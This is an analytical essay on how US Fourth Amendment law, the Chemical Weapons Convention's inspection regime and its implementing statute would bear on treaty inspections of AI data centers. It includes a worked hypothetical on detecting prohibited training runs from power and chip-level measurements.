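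Lower courts have not treated the four industries as a closed list. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit added California's massage businesses. The Tenth Circuit was more cautious in a 2024 case about a Kansas animal business that had to admit inspectors within 30 minutes of their arrival. It sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the business was closely regulated and whether warrantless inspections were reasonable. The Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary of that decision lists relevant factors including a history of warrantless inspection, how extensive the rules are, and whether other jurisdictions have similar ones.

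Business groups are still trying to narrow the exception. In its brief in *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce criticizes a trial court for reading the exception too broadly. In *Thompson v. Wilson*, the Liberty Justice Center opposes GPS tracking of lobster boats and argues that even a closely regulated business should be able to seek review before it complies. If courts accepted that argument, an AI company would get a hearing whether or not its industry counted as closely regulated. Three of the five justices in the *Patel* majority have since left the Court, so the Court may not keep the list of closely regulated industries as short as it was in Sotomayor's opinion.

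### Whether frontier AI is closely regulated

*Dewey* is the government's best argument for treating frontier AI, the development of the most capable models, as a closely regulated industry. The quarry's lawyers had argued that their industry lacked a long history of regulation. The Court answered that history cannot be the only test, because new and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, could then never qualify, however carefully Congress designed the inspections. A treaty to prevent a catastrophe from AI would rest on a finding of grave danger by the President and the Senate, which would help show the clear and significant risk to the public discussed in *Patel*.

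The nuclear comparison also helps the AI companies. Private firms have needed a federal license to own reactors since Congress first allowed them to in 1954, and inspection has come with the license, so no reactor owner ever had reason to expect otherwise. AI developers built their businesses without licenses or inspectors. Under *Dewey*, courts also consider whether regulation is already pervasive and regular, so danger alone would not be enough.

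AI regulation so far is neither pervasive nor built around inspection. The Trump administration's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2026, is four pages of recommendations to Congress. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) notes that the framework never mentions the Fourth Amendment. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not provide for on-site inspections. The federal framework also recommends overriding state AI laws. If Congress did that without passing comparable rules, the government would have even less regulation to cite in court as evidence that AI is a closely regulated industry.

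A technical industry can count as closely regulated if its regulation is old and thorough enough. In *United States v. Jamieson-McKames Pharmaceuticals* (1981), a federal appeals court put drug manufacturing in this category. But Congress had been regulating drugs since 1906, and AI laboratories have no comparable history with any federal agency. Uber and Airbnb would also fit the category more easily than an AI laboratory. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) observes that they moved into transport and housing, which were already highly regulated, so the case law seems at first glance to support officials' demands for their data. Training a general-purpose model does not put a company in an already regulated market.

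The draft agreement also creates a problem by covering every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Universities, banks, hospitals and film studios can own that many chips, and they have no trade in common. In *Barlow's*, the Supreme Court refused to let Congress open businesses in general to warrantless inspection, and Hersey and Ventura read *Dewey* as requiring Congress to proceed one industry at a time. Drafters would do better to apply the inspection rules to companies that train models using more than a stated number of FLOP, because those companies are at least in the same line of work.

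Congress could also try to create the missing regulation. *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton, Tanzman and Kellman, 1992), a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, proposed this for chemical plants. The law implementing the treaty would set up the regulatory scheme and notify plant owners to expect inspections. According to the study, the draft treaty would also have to state how often inspectors would come. A similar law for AI could require a license, which would make the industry look more like nuclear power. A court might still doubt that a new statute can make an industry closely regulated so quickly, particularly for companies that had already built their data centers.

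If frontier AI did qualify as a closely regulated industry, the government would still have to satisfy *Burger*. It could easily show a substantial interest, but it would have a harder time showing that warrantless inspections are necessary. A company cannot move a large data center overnight, and tamper-proof meters would keep recording whether or not an inspector arrived unannounced. Logs and files are easier to alter, but a judge can issue a warrant to inspect them without advance notice to the company.

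The two main proposals differ in how easily they could provide an adequate substitute for a warrant. A statute could limit routine visits to counting chips, reading meters and checking job records against declarations. Whole-lab inspection, as Choussat and Khoja describe it, lets inspectors read any internal message or code repository, so it has almost none of the limits that led the Court to uphold the junkyard law. The Chamber of Commerce's argument that a search must have a real connection to the government's interest would also be strong against whole-lab inspection.

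Drafters would lose little by requiring an administrative warrant whenever an owner refuses a routine inspection. Getting the warrant would take some hours, but the inspection would no longer depend on a court adding AI to the four industries the Supreme Court has recognized as closely regulated.

### Special needs and national security

In a separate group of cases, the Court has allowed searches without a warrant, and sometimes without any suspicion, when a "special need" beyond ordinary law enforcement makes the usual rules impractical. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), it upheld a school official's search of a student's purse after she broke the school's smoking rule. In 1989 it upheld drug tests for railway workers and for customs employees seeking sensitive posts.

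Hersey and Ventura concede that the government could make a fair argument here, since it has a strong interest in controlling chemical weapons and inspectors are not ordinary police. But they point out that the CWC allows between 24 and 108 hours before inspectors must have access, which leaves time to ask a judge for a warrant. The AI draft allows only 24 hours after its council approves an inspection. That is a short time, but it may be enough, because judges can issue warrants by telephone.

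They also say that courts have never used the exception for homes or businesses, which is an overstatement. *Griffin v. Wisconsin* (1987) upheld a warrantless search of a probationer's home under that exception. However, a probationer has fewer rights than an AI company, and no comparable case covers a laboratory.

The Court also considers whether a search program is likely to work. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), it struck down a Georgia law that required candidates for certain state offices to pass a drug test. Candidates chose the test date, so most drug users could abstain beforehand. Rotunda makes the same criticism of the CWC, which lets inspectors examine vehicles leaving a site but exempts personal cars, even though a car trunk can hold chemical weapons. An AI company could likewise argue that intrusive searches to enforce a cap on FLOP are harder to justify if developers can evade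 the cap by splitting a training run among small, undeclared clusters.

The government might instead appeal to national security. The Supreme Court rejected a version of that argument in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), known as the *Keith* case after the trial judge, Damon Keith. Federal agents had wiretapped a man accused of bombing a CIA office in Michigan, with the Attorney General's approval but no warrant. The Court held that the government needed a warrant even when investigating a threat to domestic security. It did not decide what rule should apply to foreign powers and their agents.

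Appeals courts have allowed some warrantless surveillance for foreign intelligence, including the Fifth Circuit in 1973 and the Third Circuit in 1974. Hersey and Ventura read those decisions as limited to electronic surveillance of foreign powers and their agents, probably with presidential approval. Rotunda quotes the Clinton administration's Deputy Attorney General, Jamie Gorelick, who went further in 1994 by claiming that the President could order warrantless searches to gather foreign intelligence.

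Even that claim would not help much with an AI inspection. An American developer is not normally a foreign agent, and the inspectors would be collecting information about an American company so that foreign governments could trust the United States, whereas foreign intelligence is collected to inform the United States about foreign powers.

### Whether an accusation can lead to an administrative search

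The rules in *Camara* let officials choose buildings to inspect without accusing anyone of a violation. A challenge inspection targets one site because a foreign government suspects a breach there. Most scholars who studied the CWC doubted that such a search could qualify as administrative, though some had stronger doubts than others.

Koplow (1988), in *Arms Control Inspection*, took the most moderate position. Writing about treaties with the Soviet Union, he concluded that American law would permit many verification procedures, some only with a warrant, and prohibit others entirely. Hersey and Ventura cite him for the point that administrative warrants depend on an orderly plan covering all similar properties. A request to search one data center involves no such plan.

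Tanzman was harsher in a 1988 article, which Hersey and Ventura quote. He compared one-off arms-control inspections to the general warrants that the English king's officers used against colonial merchants, the abuse that led to the Fourth Amendment. He argued that a company with no connection to chemical weapons could hardly have had notice that it was open to warrantless searches for them. He had softened by 1992, when he wrote the Defense Nuclear Agency study with Stockton and Kellman. They still found challenge inspections "especially troublesome" because such inspections rest on suspicion, but they suggested covering those at declared plants under the same regulatory scheme as routine inspections and having judges issue administrative warrants for undeclared sites.

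Hersey and Ventura opposed administrative warrants for any challenge inspection of a private site outside the chemical weapons industry. They were responding to S. 610, an April 1997 Senate bill that would have allowed administrative warrants for challenge inspections, not to the Implementation Act that Congress passed the following year. They thought such inspections were unlikely to find anything, since people can easily move and hide chemicals, and would be far broader than the brief housing inspections in *Camara*. An AI inspection might be more likely to find something, because thousands of chips are difficult to hide, but it would often be even broader.

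Rotunda also wrote before the Act passed, and he mainly addresses the text of the treaty. He argues that if the Constitution forbids warrantless workplace safety inspections, it must also forbid the CWC's more intrusive ones. The argument is persuasive against warrantless inspections but applies less to inspections under an administrative warrant, which is what *Barlow's* required. Rotunda acknowledges in a footnote that S. 495, a bill of March 1997, provided for search warrants. He recommended that Congress require a warrant based on probable cause for every CWC search.

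David Gray was more optimistic. In a 1994 article that Hersey and Ventura discuss, he proposed combining the rules on special needs and closely regulated industries. He argued that the danger of chemical weapons would lower the privacy a business could expect, and that the treaty's own procedures would guard against arbitrary searches. Hersey and Ventura call this circular, because the government's reason for wanting the search also weakens the right that would limit the search. Their objection seems correct. Every arms-control treaty deals with a serious danger, so Gray's test would rarely protect anyone.

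In *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* (1991), Burrus Carnahan, a lawyer and arms-control analyst, accepted that *Barlow's* rules out using a scheme for one industry to justify warrantless challenge inspections. But he argued that the Fourth Amendment may not restrain international inspectors, because they are not the American government. Koplow had said that foreign inspectors are bound by the same Fourth Amendment limits as the American officials who accompany or assist them. Carnahan answered with cases in which courts declined to apply the Amendment to foreign police searches of Americans abroad, even though American agents were present. Those searches, however, took place on foreign soil under foreign law, not on American property over its owner's refusal.

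In 1996 testimony on an earlier bill, the Justice Department took a middle position. It reasoned that declared chemical plants were already heavily regulated and knew that inspectors might come, so an administrative warrant would be enough, even for a challenge inspection. For an undeclared site whose owner refused entry, the government might need a criminal search warrant. The same division could work for AI, with administrative warrants for registered data centers and possibly criminal search warrants for an unlisted warehouse. Registered data centers would also know that inspectors might come, but they lack the chemical industry's years of environmental and safety regulation, so the argument for relying on administrative warrants is weaker.

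The critics also give too little weight to the second ground in *Barlow's*, which allows an administrative warrant based on specific evidence of a violation. An accusation therefore does not automatically turn an inspection into a criminal search. Workplace inspectors, for example, often act on complaints from employees. In *Marshall v. Horn Seed* (1981), a federal appeals court held that such a warrant requires less evidence than a criminal one, but that the judge must still see some reliable evidence, not just an allegation. A foreign government that would not reveal its evidence could fail even this lower test.

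The purpose of the inspection also matters. Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant* describes a May 2025 decision in which a federal judge refused to let the government conduct an immigration raid on a workplace with an administrative warrant, which requires a weaker showing than a criminal search warrant. If an AI statute punished forbidden training runs with prison, a judge might well refuse an administrative warrant for a challenge inspection too. If the usual consequence were an order to switch off the chips, the government could more plausibly call the inspection regulatory. *Burger* allows some overlap with criminal law, but the officers in that case were checking a type of business that the statute opened to inspection, and no foreign state had accused the owner of anything.

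The Supreme Court has never ruled on an arms-control inspection. Law professor John Yoo, quoted in a Cato Institute witness's testimony against the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), thought it "unclear" whether the Court would extend the warrantless-search exception to such inspections. For CWC inspections, Congress requires an administrative warrant when an owner refuses a routine inspection and a criminal warrant when an owner refuses a challenge inspection (22 USC 6725).

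## How the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections were fitted to the US Constitution

On paper, the warrant rules that Congress adopted in 1998 do not breach the CWC's promise of access for inspectors within days, because the treaty lets each country take its own constitution into account. Without that allowance, the rules could easily have put the United States in breach. An AI agreement would need both a similar allowance in the treaty and a warrant rule in the statute.

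### From accusation to entry

A country that suspects a breach can begin with steps that don't put inspectors on private property. Article IX of the treaty (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) lets it request an explanation through the OPCW's Executive Council. The Council forwards the request within 24 hours, and the suspected country has 10 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Council can have experts examine the evidence, and the accuser can call for a special session.

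The accuser can also request a challenge inspection of any facility or location in the other country without asking questions first. Hersey and Ventura point out that this includes private homes. The accuser sends the request to the Council and to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's Technical Secretariat. Part X of the Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the accuser to describe the site, identify the treaty provisions that may have been violated and supply "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion. The accuser does not have to show probable cause or meet any other standard of proof.

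The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. Afterwards, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and it can consider charging the accuser for some of the cost.

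No inspector may be a national of the accusing country or the inspected country. The accusing country may send an observer, whom the inspected country should normally accept but may refuse. The observer may contact the accusing country's embassy throughout the inspection and make recommendations to the team. If China accused an American company, none of the inspectors would be Chinese, but a Chinese observer could accompany them if the US government agreed. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues is less protective on this point because it requires only that both countries approve the inspectors.

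The deadlines run from the team's arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport. They are much tighter for a plant the country has declared to the OPCW than for an undeclared site.

| Step | Declared plant | Undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the inspected country | At least 12 hours before arrival | At least 12 hours before arrival |
| The country starts recording vehicles that leave | By hour 12 | By hour 12 |
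| The team reaches the site | By hour 24 | By hour 36 |
| The final perimeter is set | By hour 24 | By hour 108 |
| The team gets inside | By hour 27 | By hour 108 |
| The inspection ends | By hour 111 | By hour 192 |

Negotiation over the perimeter accounts for most of the difference. The accusing country draws a line around the site, at least 10 meters outside any building. If the site is a declared plant whose declared boundary already encloses that line, the boundary becomes the final perimeter. At an undeclared site, the inspected country may propose a different line, as long as it encloses all of the accusing country's. The two sides then have up to 72 hours at the site to agree, which brings the total to 108 hours with the 36 allowed for travel. If they fail to agree, the inspected country's line becomes final. The inspection itself may last 84 hours unless the inspected country agrees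 to more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), a leaflet for American companies, puts the latest finish at between 111 and 192 hours after arrival, depending on the site.

While they wait, the inspectors can photograph the exits, log the traffic and check vehicles leaving the site. They can also take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter. These rights make the long wait tolerable in chemical inspections because chemicals leave residue. Hersey and Ventura cite the arms-control analyst Kathleen Bailey, a critic of the treaty, for the view that residue testing is the best way to detect a violation. An AI developer could delete a training log or move a model over a network in much less than 108 hours, and soil samples would not detect either act. An AI agreement could allow a similar wait only if tamper-proof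 meters or copies of the logs held elsewhere had already preserved the evidence.

### The paragraph that defers to national constitutions

Paragraph 41 of Part X obliges the inspected country to allow "the greatest degree of access", but the country may take into account its constitutional obligations on property rights and on searches and seizures. This wording closely fits US law, where the Fourth Amendment limits searches and seizures and the Fifth protects property. A country may not use the paragraph to conceal a breach of the treaty. Under paragraph 42, a country that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to address the suspected breach by other means.

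These provisions are in an annex, but the annexes are as legally binding as the articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The United States could therefore answer a complaint about a blocked inspection by citing paragraph 41, even though Article IX promises inspections "anywhere without delay". It is less clear how much the paragraph permits, because "taking into account" a constitutional obligation is weaker language than making access subject to it. Another government could argue that the paragraph allows limits on a search but not a complete refusal.

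Hersey and Ventura call this the constitutional savings provision and think it is nearly useless. They believe no government could risk invoking it, because other countries would assume it had something to hide. They also find it hard to imagine what the alternative means would be, apart from the country's word that it had complied.

They are right about the politics, because the inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, and it goes to every party to the treaty, so all of them would learn of a refusal. But they underrate the alternatives. Inspectors who were refused entry would still have their samples from the perimeter. Part X also suggests looking into a room from its doorway or partly lifting a cover from a piece of equipment, which would help if the owner or a judge allowed only partial access.

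Their criticism is stronger for AI, because an inspector at the doorway of a data center would see racks of chips that look the same whatever they are computing. If an owner and a judge both kept inspectors out, the government would have to rely on evidence from elsewhere, such as the chip seller's invoices or a meter on the utility's side of the fence. Negotiators who copied paragraph 41 into an AI treaty should also agree in advance on what would count as an adequate substitute for entry, to avoid arguing about it after the first refusal.

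### The 1997 bill and its ban on injunctions

The treaty did not automatically become domestic law, so Congress had to pass a statute to implement it. Hersey and Ventura analyze the first version of S. 610, introduced on April 17, 1997, which gave owners much less protection than they eventually received.

Federal officials would have asked for the owner's consent, before or after seeking a warrant. The judge would have had to issue the warrant promptly if an affidavit showed that the treaty was in force, that the site was subject to that type of inspection, that officials had followed the proper procedures and that they would search in a reasonable way. The affidavit would not have needed to include evidence of a violation at the site, even for a challenge inspection. Refusing an inspection that the bill or the treaty required would have been unlawful, with a civil fine of up to $50,000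 for each violation, and each day of refusal would have counted as a separate violation.

The bill also barred courts from issuing an injunction or any other order that would limit the government's ability to carry out an inspection, because its drafters were worried about the treaty's deadlines. John Holum, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recognized that delays in court could unintentionally put the United States in breach. A judge who halted an inspection for a week to consider its legality would have used up all the time the treaty allows for getting inspectors inside.

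Hersey and Ventura argue that the ban on injunctions was unconstitutional because an injunction was the only remedy that suited the injury. They considered a federal law restricting injunctions in labor disputes, a Supreme Court case on wartime price controls and an appeals court case involving General Motors, and found that none of these precedents justified the ban. Their argument is especially strong for trade secrets, because an owner can sue for damages after an unlawful search, but no court order can make an inspector forget what he read. They accept that, even under the ban, a judge could have refused a warrant application that was plainly deficient under the Fourth Amendment.

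### The Senate's conditions

The treaty's opponents had a strong bargaining position. Senator Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had held the treaty in committee until President Clinton agreed to reorganize several foreign policy agencies. The administration withdrew the treaty from the Senate floor in the fall of 1996, fearing it lacked the votes. By April 1997 the administration was short of time, because the treaty would take effect on April 29 and only countries that had ratified by then would be original members.

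On April 24 the U.S. Senate (1997) consented to ratification, subject to conditions that bound the President. Helms had submitted the resolution a week earlier, on the day S. 610 was introduced, and the Senate amended it before approving it. One condition required the President to certify, before ratifying, that the government would obtain a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for any challenge inspection the owner refused. A refused routine inspection would need only an administrative warrant. By then, the relaxed warrant procedure in S. 610 had no political chance of becoming law.

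The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* attributes the criminal-warrant rule to compromise language from Helms and Trent Lott, the Senate Republican leader, which the administration was "compelled" to accept. This account is credible because the Heritage Foundation opposed the treaty and still thought it undermined the Fourth Amendment. The administration accepted the rule to win votes it needed, and an AI treaty would also need two-thirds of the Senate.

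The Senate used a condition because the treaty bans reservations, the usual way for a country to exempt itself from part of an agreement. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the record of its 1997 hearings, explains that the first condition asserted the Senate's right to add reservations anyway, without exercising it. The warrant condition governed the President's conduct within the United States without changing the country's obligations to other countries, and paragraph 41 allowed him to comply with it.

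The Senate approved the convention by 74 to 26, with 28 conditions, according to President Clinton's statement after the vote (Clinton, 1997, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). He promised to implement the conditions without prejudice to his constitutional authority, and added that a condition in a resolution cannot change how the Constitution divides power. A later president might have used that reasoning to disregard the warrant condition, but Congress made this much harder by writing the same rule into the Implementation Act, which became law on October 21, 1998.

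For almost 18 months after the treaty took effect, the United States was obliged to accept international inspections but had no statute on what to do if an owner refused. An AI agreement could leave a similar gap with worse consequences, because the draft by Scher and colleagues gives countries only 120 days to bring their chips into declared facilities. Congress would have to pass the implementing law by the time the agreement took effect.

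### Yoo's objection to the inspectors themselves

A warrant answers the objection that an inspection is an unreasonable search. John Yoo raised a different objection, about how the inspectors are chosen, in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998). The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the President to appoint officers of the United States with the Senate's consent, though Congress may let the President alone, the courts or heads of departments appoint lesser officers. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law is an officer of the United States. The OPCW's Director-General chooses the inspectors. Yoo argued that searching private property in the United States is an exercise of federal power, so the treaty gave that power to people whom no American official had appointed and whom the President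 could not remove.

The Implementation Act weakens this objection because it gives the inspectors very little power of their own. American officials seek the owner's consent, apply for the warrant and accompany the inspection team. Only the director of the US National Authority, the government's liaison with the OPCW, can require an owner to provide a sample, and the owner decides who takes it. An inspector who observes and reports under those limits looks more like an expert witness than a federal officer, though the courts have not decided the question.

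Yoo's argument would be much harder to answer under the draft AI agreement, which gives Chinese inspectors a veto over supervised training runs. A Chinese official who forbade an American company to run a lawful program on its own computers would be making a legally binding decision on American soil, which is a clearer exercise of significant authority than walking through a plant. Negotiators could reduce the problem by having foreign inspectors send their objections to an American official, who alone could order the company to stop. But that official would have to be free to overrule the inspectors, which China might not accept.

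### Consent and the administrative warrant

Section 6725 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the government to seek consent before every inspection from the owner of the premises or whoever operates, occupies or is in charge of them. If that person agrees, no warrant is necessary. He or she may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason", so a company need not claim that a trade secret is at risk or that the inspectors chose the wrong site.

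Even when a company consents, inspectors may examine only records, files, processes and structures related to compliance. They may not examine financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the treaty requires it. Congress could exclude research data from chemical inspections without defeating their purpose because inspectors can test what is in a tank. Inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement that restricted research would need the research data that this law withholds.

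If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government applies to a judge for an administrative warrant. The owner takes no part in the proceeding unless the government asks for a hearing with both sides. The government's affidavit must establish or set out:

- that the CWC is in force for the United States;
- that the site has to report data under the Act and is subject to routine inspection;
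- that the inspection has the purpose the Act prescribes for that class of chemical, such as checking that a plant's activities match its declarations;
- the items, documents and areas that officials will search and seize;
- that the inspection respects the Act's limits on how often inspectors may come;
- that the choice of site followed the treaty's procedures;
- the earliest start and latest finish;
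- that the inspection will stay within the treaty's time limits, unless the owner agrees to a longer one.

How the OPCW chooses a site to inspect depends on the chemicals there. The treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a high potential for use as weapons, Schedule 2 covers those that are toxic enough for weapons but have no large-scale commercial production, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry may make in large amounts. Inspections of Schedule 1 and 2 plants depend on the risk each plant poses. The OPCW chooses Schedule 3 plants at random, using software that accounts for geography and what the OPCW knows about each plant.

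If the affidavit covers every point, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. These points form a checklist for the neutral selection that the Supreme Court required in *Camara*. Most of the checklist would also work for declared data centers. A statute could sort them by computing capacity instead of by chemical and have software select the smaller ones at random. It could also briefly state the purpose of a visit, such as confirming that no training run exceeded the treaty's FLOP limit. Whole-lab inspection would not fit such a checklist because it involves open-ended access to messages and code.

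### The criminal warrant for challenge inspections

The criminal-warrant rule covers declared plants as well as undeclared sites, so Congress went further than the Justice Department had thought necessary in 1996.

The judge receives any information the OPCW has supplied about why the accusing country chose the site, along with that country's own evidence or reasons. The government adds the planned scope of the inspection and any other evidence of probable cause. The warrant must specify the areas, documents, data, equipment and computers that inspectors may examine or seize, the samples they may take, and the dates of the inspection. It must also name the inspectors and the federal employees who accompany them.

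Under Article IX of the treaty, an accuser needs appropriate information about possible non-compliance, but an American judge needs probable cause to believe that somebody has violated the Implementation Act. Hersey and Ventura, writing before the Act passed, predicted that the information reaching Washington would probably not include specific evidence. If so, an accusation could be proper under the treaty and still fail in an American court. If Congress implemented an AI treaty without also banning the conduct it forbids, such as oversized training runs, a judge would have no violation of domestic law on which to base probable cause.

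The government would have limited time to gather the missing evidence itself. Including the minimum 12 hours of notice, it has five days before inspectors must be inside an undeclared site, but only 39 hours at a declared plant. The Act provides that the government "may" seek a warrant, so an administration that thought an accusation weak could decline to apply and rely on paragraph 41, though this would do some diplomatic damage.

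The owner has no right to attend the warrant hearing but has some protection before the inspectors arrive. The official notice of a challenge inspection must include the evidence or reasons that the accuser gave, so the owner knows what to dispute. Section 6725 also omits the ban on injunctions that the 1997 bill contained. A company could therefore ask a court to halt the inspection if its lawyers could prepare a case in time, and the draft AI agreement would give them about a day.

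### Withholding consent and the offense of refusing entry

Section 6726 makes it unlawful to willfully refuse entry, or to disrupt, delay or impede an inspection "authorized by this chapter". This seems at first to contradict section 6725, because an owner who withholds consent has refused entry and caused a delay.

The two sections are consistent if the Act authorizes an inspection only once the government has either the owner's consent or a warrant. Until then, an owner who refuses is exercising a right that Congress expressly granted. After a judge issues the warrant, refusing becomes an offense. The change in wording since 1997 supports this reading. S. 610 would have penalized anyone who refused an inspection "as required by this Act or the Treaty", so refusing a demand that was valid under the treaty might have been enough for a penalty. Congress dropped the reference to the treaty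 and added the word "willfully", which protects an owner who honestly misunderstands what the warrant covers.

This reading leaves some cases open, such as an owner who admits the inspectors but changes his mind on the second day, when they ask to see a particular computer. People can usually withdraw consent to a search, and section 6725 does not make consent irrevocable, so the government ought to stop and apply for a warrant. But the inspection was authorized when it began, and a prosecutor could call the withdrawal a disruption. An AI statute should deal with this directly, because an AI company might well agree to a count of its chips and object only when an inspector opened a code repository. If the company risked prosecution by stopping halfway, its lawyers would probably advise it to refuse the inspection at the outset.

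### The record since 1997

The criminal-warrant rule has never been tested. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) confirmed that no country had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. The disputes that became public in 2026 went through the clarification procedure instead. No American judge has therefore had to decide whether a foreign accusation amounts to probable cause under section 6725.

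Routine inspections of American chemical plants take place on a small scale. The Act allows most types of plant to be inspected only once a year and caps the national total for the most common types at 20 inspections a year. The President must report the number to Congress annually. In 1999 Clinton gave the Secretary of Commerce authority to obtain and execute certain warrants, so a department that works closely with industry responds when an owner refuses an inspection. No published court decision appears to involve a dispute over one of these warrants. This suggests that owners generally consent, but the evidence is weak because judges hear warrant applications without the owner and can seal the papers.

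Chemical companies also have less reason to refuse inspections than AI companies would. An inspector on a routine visit to a Schedule 3 plant mostly checks that the plant's activities match its declarations, whereas an AI inspector might read the training code. The chemical industry's apparent willingness to cooperate is therefore a poor guide to how often an AI inspectorate would need a warrant.

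Governments have avoided challenge inspections even when they had strong suspicions. On April 7, 2018, a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma. A week later, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection. One of the targets, a research center at Barzah, had passed two OPCW inspections, but Syria had known about the first for more than five weeks before inspectors arrived, partly because it postponed the visit. Greengarden thinks Syria may have used that time to move or hide chlorine. A challenge inspection could have begun with as little as 12 hours' notice.

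The OPCW has also investigated under ad hoc arrangements, sending teams over the past decade to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain requested clarification through the Council, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026). Russia replied eight days later, and France sent another letter in May. In November several countries were asking Sudan to explain reports of a secret chlorine stockpile, as the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026).

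Many countries have not made the practical arrangements for a challenge inspection. As of May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 parties had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use. The OPCW still trains for these inspections, sometimes with live chemical agents, but most inspectors must leave after seven years, which makes it hard to retain experience. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported on November 23 that a quarter of the OPCW's €83 million annual budget was missing, largely because the United States had not paid its share.

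## A worked case: a foreign accusation against an American data center

No judge has ruled on a challenge inspection, so an invented case is the best way to see how the rules would work. Suppose the United States and China have ratified an agreement like the draft by Scher and colleagues. China then reports that a commercial data center in Texas, which rents out 50,000 H100-class chips to many customers, is carrying out an unreported training run above 10^24 FLOP, which the draft forbids. As evidence, China offers satellite images of the cooling plant, readings of the building's power use and a statement from an informant it will not name. The US government agrees to an inspection, which starts the draft's 24-hour deadline, but the company refuses to let anyone in.

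### How long the run would take

The draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed:

50,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 2.0 × 10^19 operations a second

At that rate the chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours. Even a run that began when the 24-hour deadline started could finish ten hours before the inspectors had a right to enter. An 8-bit format that doubled the speed would cut the time to seven hours, because the draft counts every operation in the format used if that gives the higher total.

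In a building with many customers, however, one customer would rarely have all the chips.

| Chips in the run | Time to 10^22 FLOP (must be reported) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (forbidden above this) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 8 minutes | 14 hours |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |
| 5,000 | 84 minutes | 5.9 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Inspectors who arrived after 24 hours would find a 10,000-chip run only about a third of the way to the limit. A shared building therefore gives the government more time, but also makes the warrant harder to write.

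The government could still seek a warrant if the run had finished, because a judge can authorize a search for evidence of a past crime. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours however many chips share the work, and that much use should appear in bills and job logs. Someone could delete those records, but the Stored Communications Act already lets the government require a cloud provider to preserve records for 90 days while officials seek a court order. That would help if a customer were the suspect, but much less if the provider itself were doing the training.

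### What the images and power readings would show

Satellite images could show that the building exists and that its cooling plant is under heavy load. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats such images as a supplement to stronger methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes it as "likely difficult" to classify chips' workloads from their power use when a well-resourced state is trying to hide those workloads.

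Training makes a data center's power use rise and fall in a recognizable rhythm, because the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, in simulations, at least 96% of training runs could be detected from five minutes of readings taken at least twice a second, when the operator was not hiding them. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%, so China's readings would not reveal training if they came from ordinary electricity bills.

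A clear rhythm would not prove that a prohibited training run took place either. According to Kimpson and colleagues, running a finished model on large batches of work can produce a similar cycle, and so can small training runs that an agreement permits. China would also have to show how large the run was. Total energy use is a poor guide to size because the energy needed for each operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to hide extra computation equal to at least 41% of the machine's peak capacity, based on tests on Nvidia A100 chips. If the same share applied to the Texas chips, an operator could hide about 1.75 × 10^24 operations in a day. Under the strictest conditions the paper considers, the share fell to 5.9%, still enough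 to hide 10^24 FLOP in about four days.

Sensors on the chips work much better. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip ran permitted work. Software trained only on those recordings then flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. But someone has to install the probe and make honest recordings beforehand, which an accuser outside the building cannot do.

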